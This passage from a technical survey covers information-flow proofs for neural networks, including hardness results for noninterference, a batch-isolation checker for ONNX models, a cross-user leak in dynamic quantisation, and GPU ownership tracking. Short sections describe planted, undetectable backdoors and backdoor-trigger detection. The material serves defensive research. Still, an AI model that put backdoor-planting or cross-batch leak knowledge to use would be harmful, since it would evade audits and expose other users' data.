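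Replacing softmax with a function that produces zeros does not fix the typing problem. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such function, sparsemax, in software that plans robot-arm movements. Sparsemax gives weight zero to every score at or below a threshold that depends on the scores themselves. In its simplest form, scores of 1, 0.8 and −1 get weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the third score rises above 0.4, its weight is no longer zero.

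Damera and colleagues prove that a rule that takes the union of the inputs' dependencies at every operation finds the same dependencies with sparsemax as with softmax, because it ignores the computed values. To make use of the weights that sparsemax sets to zero, they first evaluate the function and find which weights are zero at that point. On one planning task, this cut a step of the derivative calculation from 1,204 products to 63. They also derive a distance from that point within which the same weights stay zero. Information-flow labels for attention would need a similar distance and would hold only within it.

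### Normalisation

Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each block. RMS normalisation divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. For the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), the root mean square is about 0.707, so the first entry becomes 1.414. For (1, 1, 1, 1), it is 1, so the first entry stays at 1. A block that uses only the first two entries therefore still depends on the last two.

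Zeros in a model's weight matrices can keep parts of the computation separate, but a single scale computed from all of those parts makes them depend on each other again. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used a label checker on real model files and found that quantisation has this effect when it takes its scale from the smallest and largest values in a whole tensor.

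One response is to remove normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, whose normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean before rescaling. They replaced the variable scale with a constant in one place at a time, briefly retraining the model after each replacement. For the largest model (1.5 billion parameters), the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on held-out web text rose by only about 0.03.

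Removing LayerNorm also made part of the model simpler to analyse. In the smallest GPT-2, a standard estimate of each attention head's direct effect on the output had been off by 49% on average, and it became exact once LayerNorm was removed.

On a broader collection of text, however, a very small number of sequences raised the largest model's average loss from about 2.4 to 130. Someone studying typical behaviour might filter out those sequences, as Baroni and colleagues did for another comparison, but a proof about every input has to cover them.

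### Neurons that hold several concepts

Even without normalisation, a neuron is often the wrong thing to label, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose two activations store the strengths a, b and c of three concepts, none of them negative, along directions 120 degrees apart:

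h₁ = a − b/2 − c/2 and h₂ = 0.87b − 0.87c.

The rule gives h₁ the labels of all three concepts and h₂ those of two. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁). If at most one concept is present, this neuron returns exactly a, because b and c can only push h₁ below zero, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. So b and c have no influence on its output for those inputs. But if a and b are both 1, it returns 0.5 instead of 1, so b does influence it. The labels on h₁ and h₂ and the weights aren't enough to determine whether b and c influence the neuron, because that also depends on which concepts can occur together.

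### What a claim about a direction would need

Suppose we want to prove that a direction v in the residual stream is powerless, meaning that adding any multiple of v to the stream at some layer leaves the output unchanged. Let r be the stream's vector at that layer, and let A₁, …, Aₖ be all the matrices that take the stream as input after that point. These include the query, key and value matrices of later attention heads, the first matrix of each later feed-forward layer, and the unembedding, which converts the final vector into a score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

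Leaving normalisation aside for now, it is enough that every one of these matrices sends v to zero:

A₁v = A₂v = … = Aₖv = 0.

The next block to read the stream receives A(r + tv) = Ar + tAv = Ar for any number t. It gets the same input as before, so it adds the same vector w, and the stream becomes r + w + tv. The same argument applies to every later block and to the unembedding. If one matrix does not send v to zero, that block's input changes. The effect might cancel later, but a proof would have to show that it does.

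A matrix's null space is the set of directions it sends to zero. The feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small described earlier has a large null space because it outputs far fewer numbers than it has activations. But GPT-2's unembedding maps the 768 numbers in the residual stream to 50,257, so it need not send any direction to zero.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies about a dozen directions that GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps to nearly zero. Some neurons in the final layer write almost exclusively to these directions. Those neurons would seem to have very little effect on the output if one considered only the unembedding.

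They do have an effect, mostly through LayerNorm. Lengthening the stream's vector changes the LayerNorm scale, which shrinks all the scores together and makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the LayerNorm scale held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six of these "entropy neurons", and for some of the six, holding the scale constant removed most of the effect. The team found such neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar effect, apparently through RMS normalisation, for some directions that a separate network had extracted from a model's activations.

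The algebra explains why normalisation needs separate treatment. The squared length of the new vector is

|r + tv|² = |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|²,

which grows without limit as t grows. RMS normalisation therefore divides by an ever larger number, and a block that used to receive Ar/ρ, where ρ is the old scale, receives something smaller unless Ar was already zero. Satisfying the null-space condition doesn't make v powerless.

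LayerNorm creates one exact exception because it subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change its result. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (6, 6, 5, 5) give identical results. If every block and the unembedding read the stream through LayerNorm, changing the stream along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) cannot affect the network's output, whatever the trained weights are. The layer rule also misses this, because the proof relies on a cancellation.

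At the last layer, we can sometimes prove the weaker claim that a component cannot change the top-ranked word. This holds if the component is in the final block and writes only to the unembedding's exact null space, and the model adds no bias after RMS normalisation. The component can then only multiply all the scores by the same positive number, which does not change which is highest. It can still change the probabilities. If two words score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%, and halving both scores reduces it to 62%.

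### What could make typing useful

The most direct remedy is to build exact zeros into the model before training and keep them fixed during training. The zeros have to separate whole groups of values at every layer, including in the residual stream. Each group also needs its own normalisation. In the example above, normalising the first two entries by themselves gives (1, 1) whatever the last two are. A developer who wants such a guarantee must decide before training which groups to keep separate.

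Attaching labels to directions would suit superposition better and would work well for weighted sums. Suppose a public number p and a secret t are stored as the pair (p + t, p − t). Both entries contain the secret, but their sum is 2p, so a rule that tracked directions could label the sum public. But if the layer first applies a ReLU to each entry, the sum at p = 0 is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, which reveals the secret's size. Labels on directions therefore work only if the nonlinear functions also keep the chosen directions separate.

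Someone would also have to find the directions. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they do, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm. A proof requires exact zeros, and a tendency to favour certain coordinates is much weaker than that.

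Graded labels would record how much a source can change a value, not just whether it can. They require a bound on how much each operation can amplify a change, and they still do not account for cancellation. In the running example, changing s by 1 can change each neuron by at most 1 and the skip connection by 1, so adding the three gives a bound of 3, although the true effect is 0. With the last weight at 0.99, the bound is 2.99 and the true effect is 0.01.

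## How hard it is to decide noninterference for a trained network

Whether part of a trained network can influence its output depends on the values of the weights, and labels cannot give an exact answer. Wurm has worked out how much computation an exact answer can require.

The task is to decide whether a network N satisfies noninterference, given a list of its public inputs. All other inputs are secret, and each input can be any real number.

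Wurm proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is defined the same way for "yes" answers. A co-NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in co-NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

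### Why a leak is easy to confirm

The first half of the proof uses a two-copy encoding, the network version of self-composition. With x public and s secret, add a second secret s′:

N₁(x, s, s′) = N(x, s) and N₂(x, s, s′) = N(x, s′).

N satisfies noninterference exactly when N₁ and N₂ compute the same function, so any program that decides whether two networks are equivalent can also decide noninterference.

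A record of which neurons are on and which are off in each copy, N₁ and N₂, can serve as a certificate for a leak. This is safer than using an input on which the copies differ, because that input's numbers might have a great many digits. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, every ReLU(z) is either z or 0, so both copies are weighted sums. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether any input fits the pattern and makes the outputs differ.

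For example, take the perturbed network from earlier, f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − 0.99s. Suppose the certificate has the first neuron on and the second off in both copies. The outputs are then x + 0.01s and x + 0.01s′, and the conditions are x + s ≥ 0, x + s′ ≥ 0 and s > s′. The values x = 0, s = 1 and s′ = 0 satisfy them, which confirms the leak. If the last weight is 1 instead of 0.99, no activation pattern lets the outputs differ.

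Confirming there is no leak is harder. The two copies in this example together have four neurons and at most 16 patterns. Two copies of a 100-neuron network have up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰. A good solver can skip most of them, but there may be no short proof. If every true noninterference claim had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most researchers also doubt.

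The same construction works for a neuron inside the network, by cutting its incoming connections and treating its activation as a new secret input. The neuron cannot influence the output exactly when the new network satisfies noninterference. Deciding whether a chosen set of neurons can be deleted without changing the function is a slightly different problem, which *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows is as hard as deciding whether two networks are equivalent. This is because any two networks can be connected to a final neuron that computes the difference of their outputs, and removing that neuron changes nothing exactly when the two networks are equivalent.

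### A network that encodes a logical formula

The second half of the proof shows that the problem really is as hard as anything in co-NP. It starts from formulas such as

(a or b) and (not a).

Each bracket is a clause. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every clause true, and deciding that a formula is *un*satisfiable is a standard co-NP-complete problem, even with at most three terms per clause. Wurm turns the formula into a ReLU network:

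- Each variable becomes an input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network computes 2(z − ½) as the value of the variable and 2(½ − z) as the value of its negation, cutting both off below 0 and above 1.
- Each clause adds up the values of its terms and cuts the sum off at 1.
- M is the sum over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of true clauses.
- With m clauses in total, the output is g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

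For inputs of 0 and 1, g is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Inputs in between can't raise M above the number of clauses that are true after every input is rounded to 0 or 1, with ½ going to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, every term in it was already 0 before rounding, so the clause added nothing to M.

In the example, a = 0 and b = 1 give M = 2 and g = 1, while a = b = ½ gives M = 0 and g = 0, so the output depends on the input. Adding a third clause, (not b), makes the formula unsatisfiable, and g is then 0 for every input. For example, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 give M = 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1 and g = ReLU(1 − 2) = 0.

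Finally, we make all the inputs secret. Noninterference then means that g is constant, which is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for deciding noninterference would therefore also decide unsatisfiability quickly. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only about 1,200 neurons.

### Programs with and without loops

Dam, in *Decidability and Proof Systems for Language-Based Noninterference Relations*, proves for a small programming language what Sabelfeld and Myers sketched, that loops make noninterference undecidable, and points out that a stricter property is decidable, as long as questions about the language's expressions are. The stricter property compares runs step by step and assumes that other threads may change public variables at any time. It therefore rejects

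`l := 0; if l = 1 then l := h else skip`

which is harmless when it runs alone.

A ReLU network is closer to a program without loops. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, show that noninterference is co-NP-complete for loop-free programs whose variables are all true or false. By this measure, noninterference is no harder to decide for a trained network than for a simple program, although the network is usually far bigger and more densely connected.

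Measuring *how much* leaks is harder. In one example, the secret is two random bits. A program that checks it against a fixed password leaks 0.81 bits on average, and one that copies it to the output leaks 2 bits. These two are easy to compare, but in general, deciding which of two loop-free programs leaks more is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. Wurm expects the counting versions for ReLU networks to be equally hard but has not proved it.

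### Does a tolerance make the problem harder?

Wurm says that practitioners want a version of the test with a tolerance, since trained networks will usually fail the exact one, and that this version "sits a level higher" in the polynomial hierarchy. The first level contains NP, for claims of the form "there is an input such that…", and co-NP, for claims of the form "for every input…". Claims on the second level combine the two forms. Those that begin "there is… such that for every…" make up the class Σ₂P, and those that begin "for every… there is…" make up Π₂P.

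Wurm's tolerant property, output indistinguishability, compares two sets of inputs, such as applicants with and without a protected attribute. It holds if, for every input in either set, some input in the other has an output within δ. Wurm proves that deciding whether the property holds is in Π₂P, which is an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. The conjecture is unproven, so the paper does not establish that the tolerant version is harder than the exact one.

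It is also a different property from the tolerance defined earlier, because it doesn't require the two inputs to agree on x. Consider the network

f(x, s) = ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(s − x) = |x − s|

with x between 0 and 1. When s = 0 the output is x, and when s = 1 it is 1 − x. Both groups produce every output from 0 to 1, so they are indistinguishable even with δ = 0. But for someone with x = 0, changing s from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. An individual applicant would hardly call that no influence.

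The version that keeps x fixed stays on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. A leak can be certified as before, except that the two outputs must now differ by more than δ. The hardness proof based on the formula network still works, because the network's output either never changes or takes both the values 0 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 gives the same answer as exact equality. Wurm's 2024 paper proves that a closely related problem is co-NP-complete, namely deciding whether any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other.

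Claims about decisions are also on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm shows that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's classification stays the same whenever a protected attribute is swapped. A tolerance or a decision threshold may make a claim much more likely to be true, but neither makes the hardest cases easier to decide.

### Backdoor triggers and faulty weights

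A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels, that forces the output to a class an attacker chose. The rest of the image then has no influence on the output. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether *some* patch makes the network assign the attacker's class to *every* image that contains it.

Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂P-complete if the patch's values come from a finite set. A 3-by-3 patch with 256 grey levels has 256⁹ possibilities, about 5 × 10²¹, and checking even one of them is a co-NP problem. In general, even instant answers to polynomially many co-NP questions would not be enough to decide the problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. It is not known whether the problem is equally hard when patches can contain any real number. The proof fails for real values because an input of ½ makes both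 a variable and its negation count as false.

All of this assumes that the weights are fixed. But memory faults can change weights, and analog chips store them imprecisely, so we may also need to know whether *some* weights within given ranges could produce a bad output. That problem is no longer linear, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations. For example, if a network applies the same weight w twice in a row to an input of 1, its output is w². To get an output of 2, w has to be ±√2, which has no finite decimal expansion.

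Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers believe this class is harder than NP. The result holds even for networks without nonlinear functions, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed, and even when the ranges are very narrow. But the proof needs some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks.

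### Finding a circuit

Proposing a circuit involves a similar search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether a given number of neurons in a fully connected network is enough to reproduce the network's output when all the others are removed.

Deciding whether some circuit of a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it and comparing the outputs, but finding one is hard. If the circuit has to work for every input, the problem becomes Σ₂P-complete, because checking a proposed circuit is then hard too. The problem stays hard when the number of layers is limited, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of fast approximation.

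They suggest that this gap helps explain why some circuits match a model on test data but fail elsewhere. A common way to find circuits is to remove components one at a time as long as the output barely changes. This method is fast and can produce a working circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential, but the circuit may still contain many useless neurons.

A computer can settle small cases by checking every possibility. For example, to test whether removing any combination of 20 particular neurons changes the network's output on a given input, it can try all of the about one million combinations.

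### Rounding

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) find in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the rounding done by real hardware usually makes verification neither easier nor harder. They study whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, with both described by linear inequalities. This problem is NP-complete with or without rounding. Certificates are simpler with rounding because each number has a fixed number of bits. For noninterference, two inputs that expose a leak are enough to serve as a certificate.

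An earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues suggested that rounding makes verification much harder, specifically PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues attribute this hardness to two special conditions. The specification must refer to individual bits, and the precision must be a separate input, so a seven-digit number can specify million-bit arithmetic. A model stored in 8-bit or 32-bit numbers doesn't meet the second condition.

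Rounding can still change whether noninterference holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The same rounding lets s affect the output of the network from the first section, even though the paths from s cancel in exact arithmetic. At x = 1, a single-precision computer returns 1 when s = 0 but 0 when s = 2²⁴. So a proof of noninterference in exact arithmetic does not automatically apply to the deployed model.

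### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The results so far are about the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular backdoor might still be easy to spot. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find by running the model. For some simple training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

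This also limits what an honest trainer can get certified. Suppose a training method produces models whose decisions never change when the input changes slightly, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such models. A sound and efficient certifier must reject every backdoored model. It must then also reject almost every honest one, since otherwise anyone could use its verdicts to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one way out, which is for the trainer to prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, including its random choices.

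### Networks that are easy to check

A given trained network may still be easy to verify. The hardness proofs use networks that encode logical formulas, and training on data may never produce similar networks.

Some kinds of network are provably easier. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that for networks with one hidden layer, the work grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. With two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with one of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. With 100 inputs, however, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur.

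Verification stays hard under small random changes to a network's weights, according to a 2026 result by Soltanalian that Wurm describes. Even with random noise added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verification becomes a challenge in practice at a few million neurons.

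A more promising approach is to train the network to be easy to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) lists several methods that do this by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. If the constant is small enough, it follows immediately that small changes to the input cannot alter a decision that is far from the threshold.

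Using one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space need not reduce accuracy, at least in theory. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a two-class classifier can be certified on each of a finite set of inputs using the Lipschitz constant in that input's neighbourhood, then another classifier makes the same predictions on those inputs and can be certified on all of them using a single global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that classifier.

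## Static analysis of a model's computation graph: isolating users in a batch

A service that runs a language model for one user at a time leaves much of its hardware idle. Most services therefore collect requests from several users, process them in a single pass through the model, and send each user the matching part of the result. Engineers call this batched inference. Suppose a batch contains inputs x₁, x₂, …, and yᵢ is the output for user i. The users expect that

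yᵢ depends only on xᵢ, for every user i.

This is noninterference, with the other users' inputs as the source. It protects each user because nobody else can influence their answer and their data cannot show up in anyone else's.

Someone who tampers with a model's computation graph before deployment can make it mix the data of users in the same batch. Many models come from public hubs where few people inspect them, and even a small language model such as Google's Gemma-2B has more than 4,000 operators in its graph, too many to audit by hand. Küchler and colleagues therefore built the Batch Isolation Checker, which tries to prove from the graph alone that one user's input cannot affect another user's output. It is probably the clearest working example so far of information-flow analysis inside a model.

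### Labels for users

The checker reads models in ONNX, an open format that stores a network as a graph of standard operators. It replaces each operator with a version that computes labels instead of numbers. Every tensor (array of numbers) gets a "shadow tensor" of the same shape, whose labels record which users may have influenced the corresponding numbers.

Each user's part of the input starts with that user's number as its label, and the weights start with a neutral label. The checker then works through the graph one operator at a time. Finally, it checks that every element of the output yᵢ has only the label i.

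The obvious label for a value is the set of users who may have influenced it. In a batch of 64 users, though, storing such a set takes 64 bits, twice as much as an ordinary 32-bit number. The checker can manage with less because it doesn't need to know exactly who contributed to a value, only whether it was nobody, one particular user or several users. The smallest and largest user numbers are enough for that. A label has the form (F, lo, hi), where F is a set of flags, and two labels combine by the rule

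(F, lo, hi) ⋆ (G, lo′, hi′) = (F ∪ G, min(lo, lo′), max(hi, hi′)).

User 3's label is (∅, 3, 3), and combining it with user 5's gives (∅, 3, 5). Adding user 4 also gives (∅, 3, 5), so the label doesn't show whether user 4 contributed. This doesn't matter, because a value that depends on both users 3 and 5 is already a violation if it reaches the output. The neutral label, (∅, +∞, −∞), leaves any label combined with it unchanged.

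Combining labels can never raise lo or lower hi, so a mixed label, where lo is less than hi, can never become single. The model can discard a mixed value, but anything it computes from that value will also have a mixed label.

The flags distinguish constants from random numbers. Neither depends on a user, but a constant's value is available to the checker in advance, and some of the rules below rely on this.

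### Rules for operators

Most operators need only a simple rule:

- **Elementwise functions of one tensor**, such as ReLU, keep each element's label.
- **Elementwise functions of two tensors**, such as addition, combine the two labels at each position.
- **Matrix products, convolutions and maxima** combine the labels of all the elements that contribute to each result.
- **Reshaping** rearranges the shadow tensor in the same way as the data.

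Operators that select elements by position need more care. ONNX's Gather operator, for example, copies the elements at positions listed in a second tensor, the index. If the index is a constant, the checker can determine which elements the operator will copy and needs only their labels. A random index could point to any element, so a sound rule has to account for all of them.

An index can also come from a user. A language model first uses each word's number to look up a row in a table of weights. The weights have neutral labels, but the choice of row reveals the word. This is an implicit flow, like a branch on a secret, so a sound rule must add the user's label to the result.

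The method is sound for much the same reason as the type system of Volpano, Smith and Irvine. If two batches agree on user 1's input, every element labeled neutral or 1, including y₁, has the same value in both runs, because each operator computes such elements only from elements with those labels. If the model draws random numbers, the argument applies to each possible set of draws, so the probabilities of user 1's answers don't depend on the other users.

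### A two-user example

Let user 1 send (1, 2) and user 2 send (3, 4). The batch is a table with one row per user, and a layer multiplies it by a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). The first result for user 1 is

1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

Two of these four numbers have user 1's label, and the two weights are neutral. The combined label has lo = min(1, +∞, 1, +∞) = 1 and hi = max(1, −∞, 1, −∞) = 1, so it is still user 1's. The labels of the other results are computed the same way.

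Suppose the next operator finds the largest number in the whole batch, 15, and divides every element by it. The maximum depends on both rows, so its label has lo = 1 and hi = 2. The division then passes this mixed label to every element.

| Step | User 1's values | Labels | User 2's values | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| After the matrix product | 7, 0 | 1, 1 | 15, 2 | 2, 2 |
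| After dividing by the batch maximum | 0.47, 0 | mixed | 1, 0.13 | mixed |

The checker correctly rejects this graph. If user 2 sent (6, 8) instead, the maximum would be 30 and user 1's first value would fall from 0.47 to 0.23. Taking a separate maximum for each row would fix the problem, because user 1's row would have a maximum of 7 with user 1's label, and user 2's row would have a maximum of 15 with user 2's label.

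Like any label-based method, the checker can also reject a harmless graph, such as one that adds the batch maximum to a value and later subtracts it.

### Why the labels stay separate

In a dense layer, every output takes on the labels of every input, which made labels on individual inputs useless. Labels spread just as fast here, but they stay within a row because the weights only mix features in the same row, and everything in a row belongs to the same user.

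We can compare the two cases directly by treating the whole batch as one long vector. With 32 users and 768 features each, the vector has 24,576 entries. The layer multiplies it by a matrix with 32 copies of the weights along its diagonal, one per user, and zeros everywhere else. About 97% of this matrix is zero. Unlike zeros scattered at random, these are in the same places at every layer, so no number of layers can carry a label from one user to another. Training can't make them nonzero either, because they come from how the batch is arranged and aren't weights.

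The other parts of a standard transformer also keep users' computations separate. Attention averages only over positions in one user's text, and normalisation computes a separate scale for each position. The standard design therefore already has the exact zeros and separate normalisation that a developer would otherwise have to build in.

The proof also doesn't depend on the values of the trained weights, so it still holds after retraining as long as the graph and the constants used as indices stay the same. But it doesn't show which parts of a user's own input affect the answer, since those parts all have the same label.

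### Results on public models

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on models from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face, a public hub for models. They took all 519 repositories with permissive licences. Many repositories offer the same model at several levels of precision, so they kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. That left 1,680 files, totalling about a terabyte.

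| Outcome | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21% |
| Found to leak | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

To get a verdict, a file had to be valid ONNX, and the software had to be able to work out a fixed size for every tensor in it. The model also had to use batching, with a known dimension separating the users, and the checker needed a rule for every operator in the graph. The 1,050 files without a verdict failed at least one of these requirements, so they are not evidence for or against isolation.

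Some of these obstacles come from analysing many unfamiliar models at once. The team had to guess input sizes and batch dimensions from input names and check special cases by hand, whereas engineers deploying their own model would already know them. Missing operator rules are a more lasting problem because new operators keep appearing.

Of the 630 files that got a verdict, 43% leaked. This is probably not a good estimate for models in general, because the leaks came from 8-bit quantisation and the team deliberately included 8-bit versions.

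The checker analyzed even the most complex models in less than 30 minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors and no GPU, and each graph needs only one analysis for a given set of input sizes. Because it ignores the values of the trained weights, it avoids the hardness results for ReLU networks, which would apply to a solver that reasons about those values.

### The leak in dynamic quantisation

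The team traced the leaks to a single operator. ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* converts ordinary numbers to integers from 0 to 255, which take less memory and are faster to multiply. It does this by dividing each number by a step size and rounding, where

step = (max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255.

Dynamic quantisation computes the step as the model runs, from the largest and smallest values in the entire tensor, which includes every user in the batch. Static quantisation fixes the step in advance, so the step is a constant with a neutral label.

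In the two-user example, the values after the matrix product run from 0 to 15, so the step is 15/255, or 1/17. User 1's value of 7 becomes the integer 119, which stands for exactly 7. If user 2's input were 51 times larger, the largest value would be 765 and the step would be 3. User 1's 7 would then become the integer 2, which stands for 6. The rest of the model would work with a different number even though user 1's request had not changed.

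Küchler and colleagues describe this leak as unintended and potentially difficult to exploit. But Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues later reported in *Quantamination* (2026) that an attacker could in theory recover part or all of another user's input from the same batch. They found that at least four of the most popular machine-learning frameworks leak across the batch by default or can do so in some configurations.

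Giving each user a separate step size fixes this. User 1's step would then be 7/255 whatever user 2 sent. Some software already uses smaller groups of values for other reasons. NVIDIA's *DynamicQuantize*, for example, computes a separate scale for each block of 16 values along one of the tensor's last two dimensions.

This keeps users apart if the 16 values are features of one user. But in a table with one row per user, the second-to-last dimension is the batch, so blocks along it would make 16 users share a scale. The layer also takes a second scale as an input, which it uses to compress the block scales, and this scale must not be computed from the whole batch either. A label checker can answer such questions from the graph if it has a rule for the operator.

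### What the proof takes for granted

Each proof covers one fixed set of input sizes. A model certified for 8 users and 512 words might still contain a path between users at another size, so operators have to check every variant they deploy. The checker cannot handle models whose tensor sizes depend on the data. It also doesn't treat sizes as secret, although a service can pad short texts to hide their length.

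The remaining assumptions are about the software around the graph. The server must assemble batches and return results correctly, and a user's position in the batch must not depend on anyone's data. Language models also keep a cache of earlier computations for each conversation, and the software that stores it outside the graph must not mix users up. The compiler must translate the graph faithfully, which is a strong condition because rounding can differ with the size of the batch. The analysis does not cover timing.

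An analysis of the model's graph would not catch bugs in the software around the model. In 2023, for example, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in a caching system let some users see the titles of other users' chats.

### Tracking ownership on the GPU

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar labels while the model is running, so that the serving framework, the software that forms batches and schedules work on the GPU, no longer has to be trusted. The framework handles only data encrypted with a different key for each user. A separate monitor of about 5,600 lines of code decrypts the data and launches the GPU's kernels, small programs for steps such as a matrix product.

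The monitor records one owner for each segment of GPU memory. Before launching a kernel, it applies a rule that describes which segments the kernel reads and writes. If all the user data that feeds an output segment has the same owner, the segment gets that owner. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the kernel. A kernel that computed one quantisation step from several users' data should therefore never run. When results leave the GPU, the monitor encrypts them with the owner's key, so a user who receives someone else's result can't read it.

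Labelling each number separately would be far too slow. For example, one kernel adds a bias to every row of a table and applies a ReLU. For B rows and H columns, conventional tracking takes 7 × B × H operations, while tracking whole rows takes 2B + 1. With 32 rows and 4,096 columns, tracking whole rows takes 65 operations instead of about 900,000. The monitor also does this work on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier kernels.

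In tests on two serving frameworks, vLLM and DistServe, the monitor reduced throughput by at most 4.1%. A version that also protects users from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7%, mostly because of the encrypted connection between processor and GPU.

Running kernels at the same time creates a problem that a static graph does not have. If one kernel reads user A's data while another overwrites it with user B's, the result would be labeled as A's but contain B's data. The monitor prevents this by making a kernel wait until any conflicting reads or writes elsewhere on the GPU have finished.

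The guarantee holds only if the rules are correct. Shi and colleagues wrote them by hand for 29 families of kernels. To look for flows the rules had missed, they translated the kernels into C++ and used symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths without fixing its inputs. When a kernel's source code is unavailable, they suggest inferring its rule from sample runs, but acknowledge that the analysis may then be unsound.

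## Architectures in which the connection does not exist

The Batch Isolation Checker can ignore the trained weights because a standard transformer has no path from one user's row to another's. A designer can deliberately exclude paths from other sources too, and models that generate text from left to right already have one guarantee of this kind.

### The causal mask

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or word fragment) from the tokens before it. During training it makes these predictions at every position of a text at once, so a causal mask is needed to prevent it from using later tokens. The mask lets position t attend only to positions 1 to t.

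Let x₁, …, xₙ be the tokens and h(t, ℓ) the vector at position t after block ℓ. The claim is that h(t, ℓ) depends only on x₁, …, xₜ. The proof is by induction over the blocks:

- **Before the first block**, h(t, 0) depends only on the token xₜ and the position number t.
- **Attention.** Suppose the claim holds after block ℓ − 1. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position j from h(j, ℓ − 1) alone. The score that position t gives to position j comes from query t and key j. The mask replaces this score with −∞ whenever j is later than t. Since exp(−∞) = 0, later positions drop out of both the top and the bottom of the softmax formula. The result is a weighted average over positions 1 to t, with weights that also come only from those positions, and by assumption none of them depends on a token after t.
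- **The rest of the block** (the residual addition, normalisation and feed-forward layer) treats each position separately, so it brings in nothing from later positions.

The unembedding also treats each position separately. The prediction at position t is therefore independent of all later tokens, for any weights.

For example, suppose position 2 gives scores of 1, 2 and 5 to the first three positions. The mask removes the 5, so the weights are 0.27, 0.73 and 0. Raising the 5 to 50 changes nothing. On a real computer, the values these weights multiply must also be finite, because 0 × ∞ gives "not a number" instead of 0.

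The argument works because "no later than" is transitive. A mask that blocks only one pair of positions may not stop information from passing between them. Suppose position 3 can attend to position 2 but not to position 1, and position 2 can attend to position 1. After one block, position 2 holds information about token 1, which can reach position 3 in the next block.

Several common operations would break the proof:

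- normalisation that uses an average over all positions;
- dynamic quantisation with one step size for the whole text;
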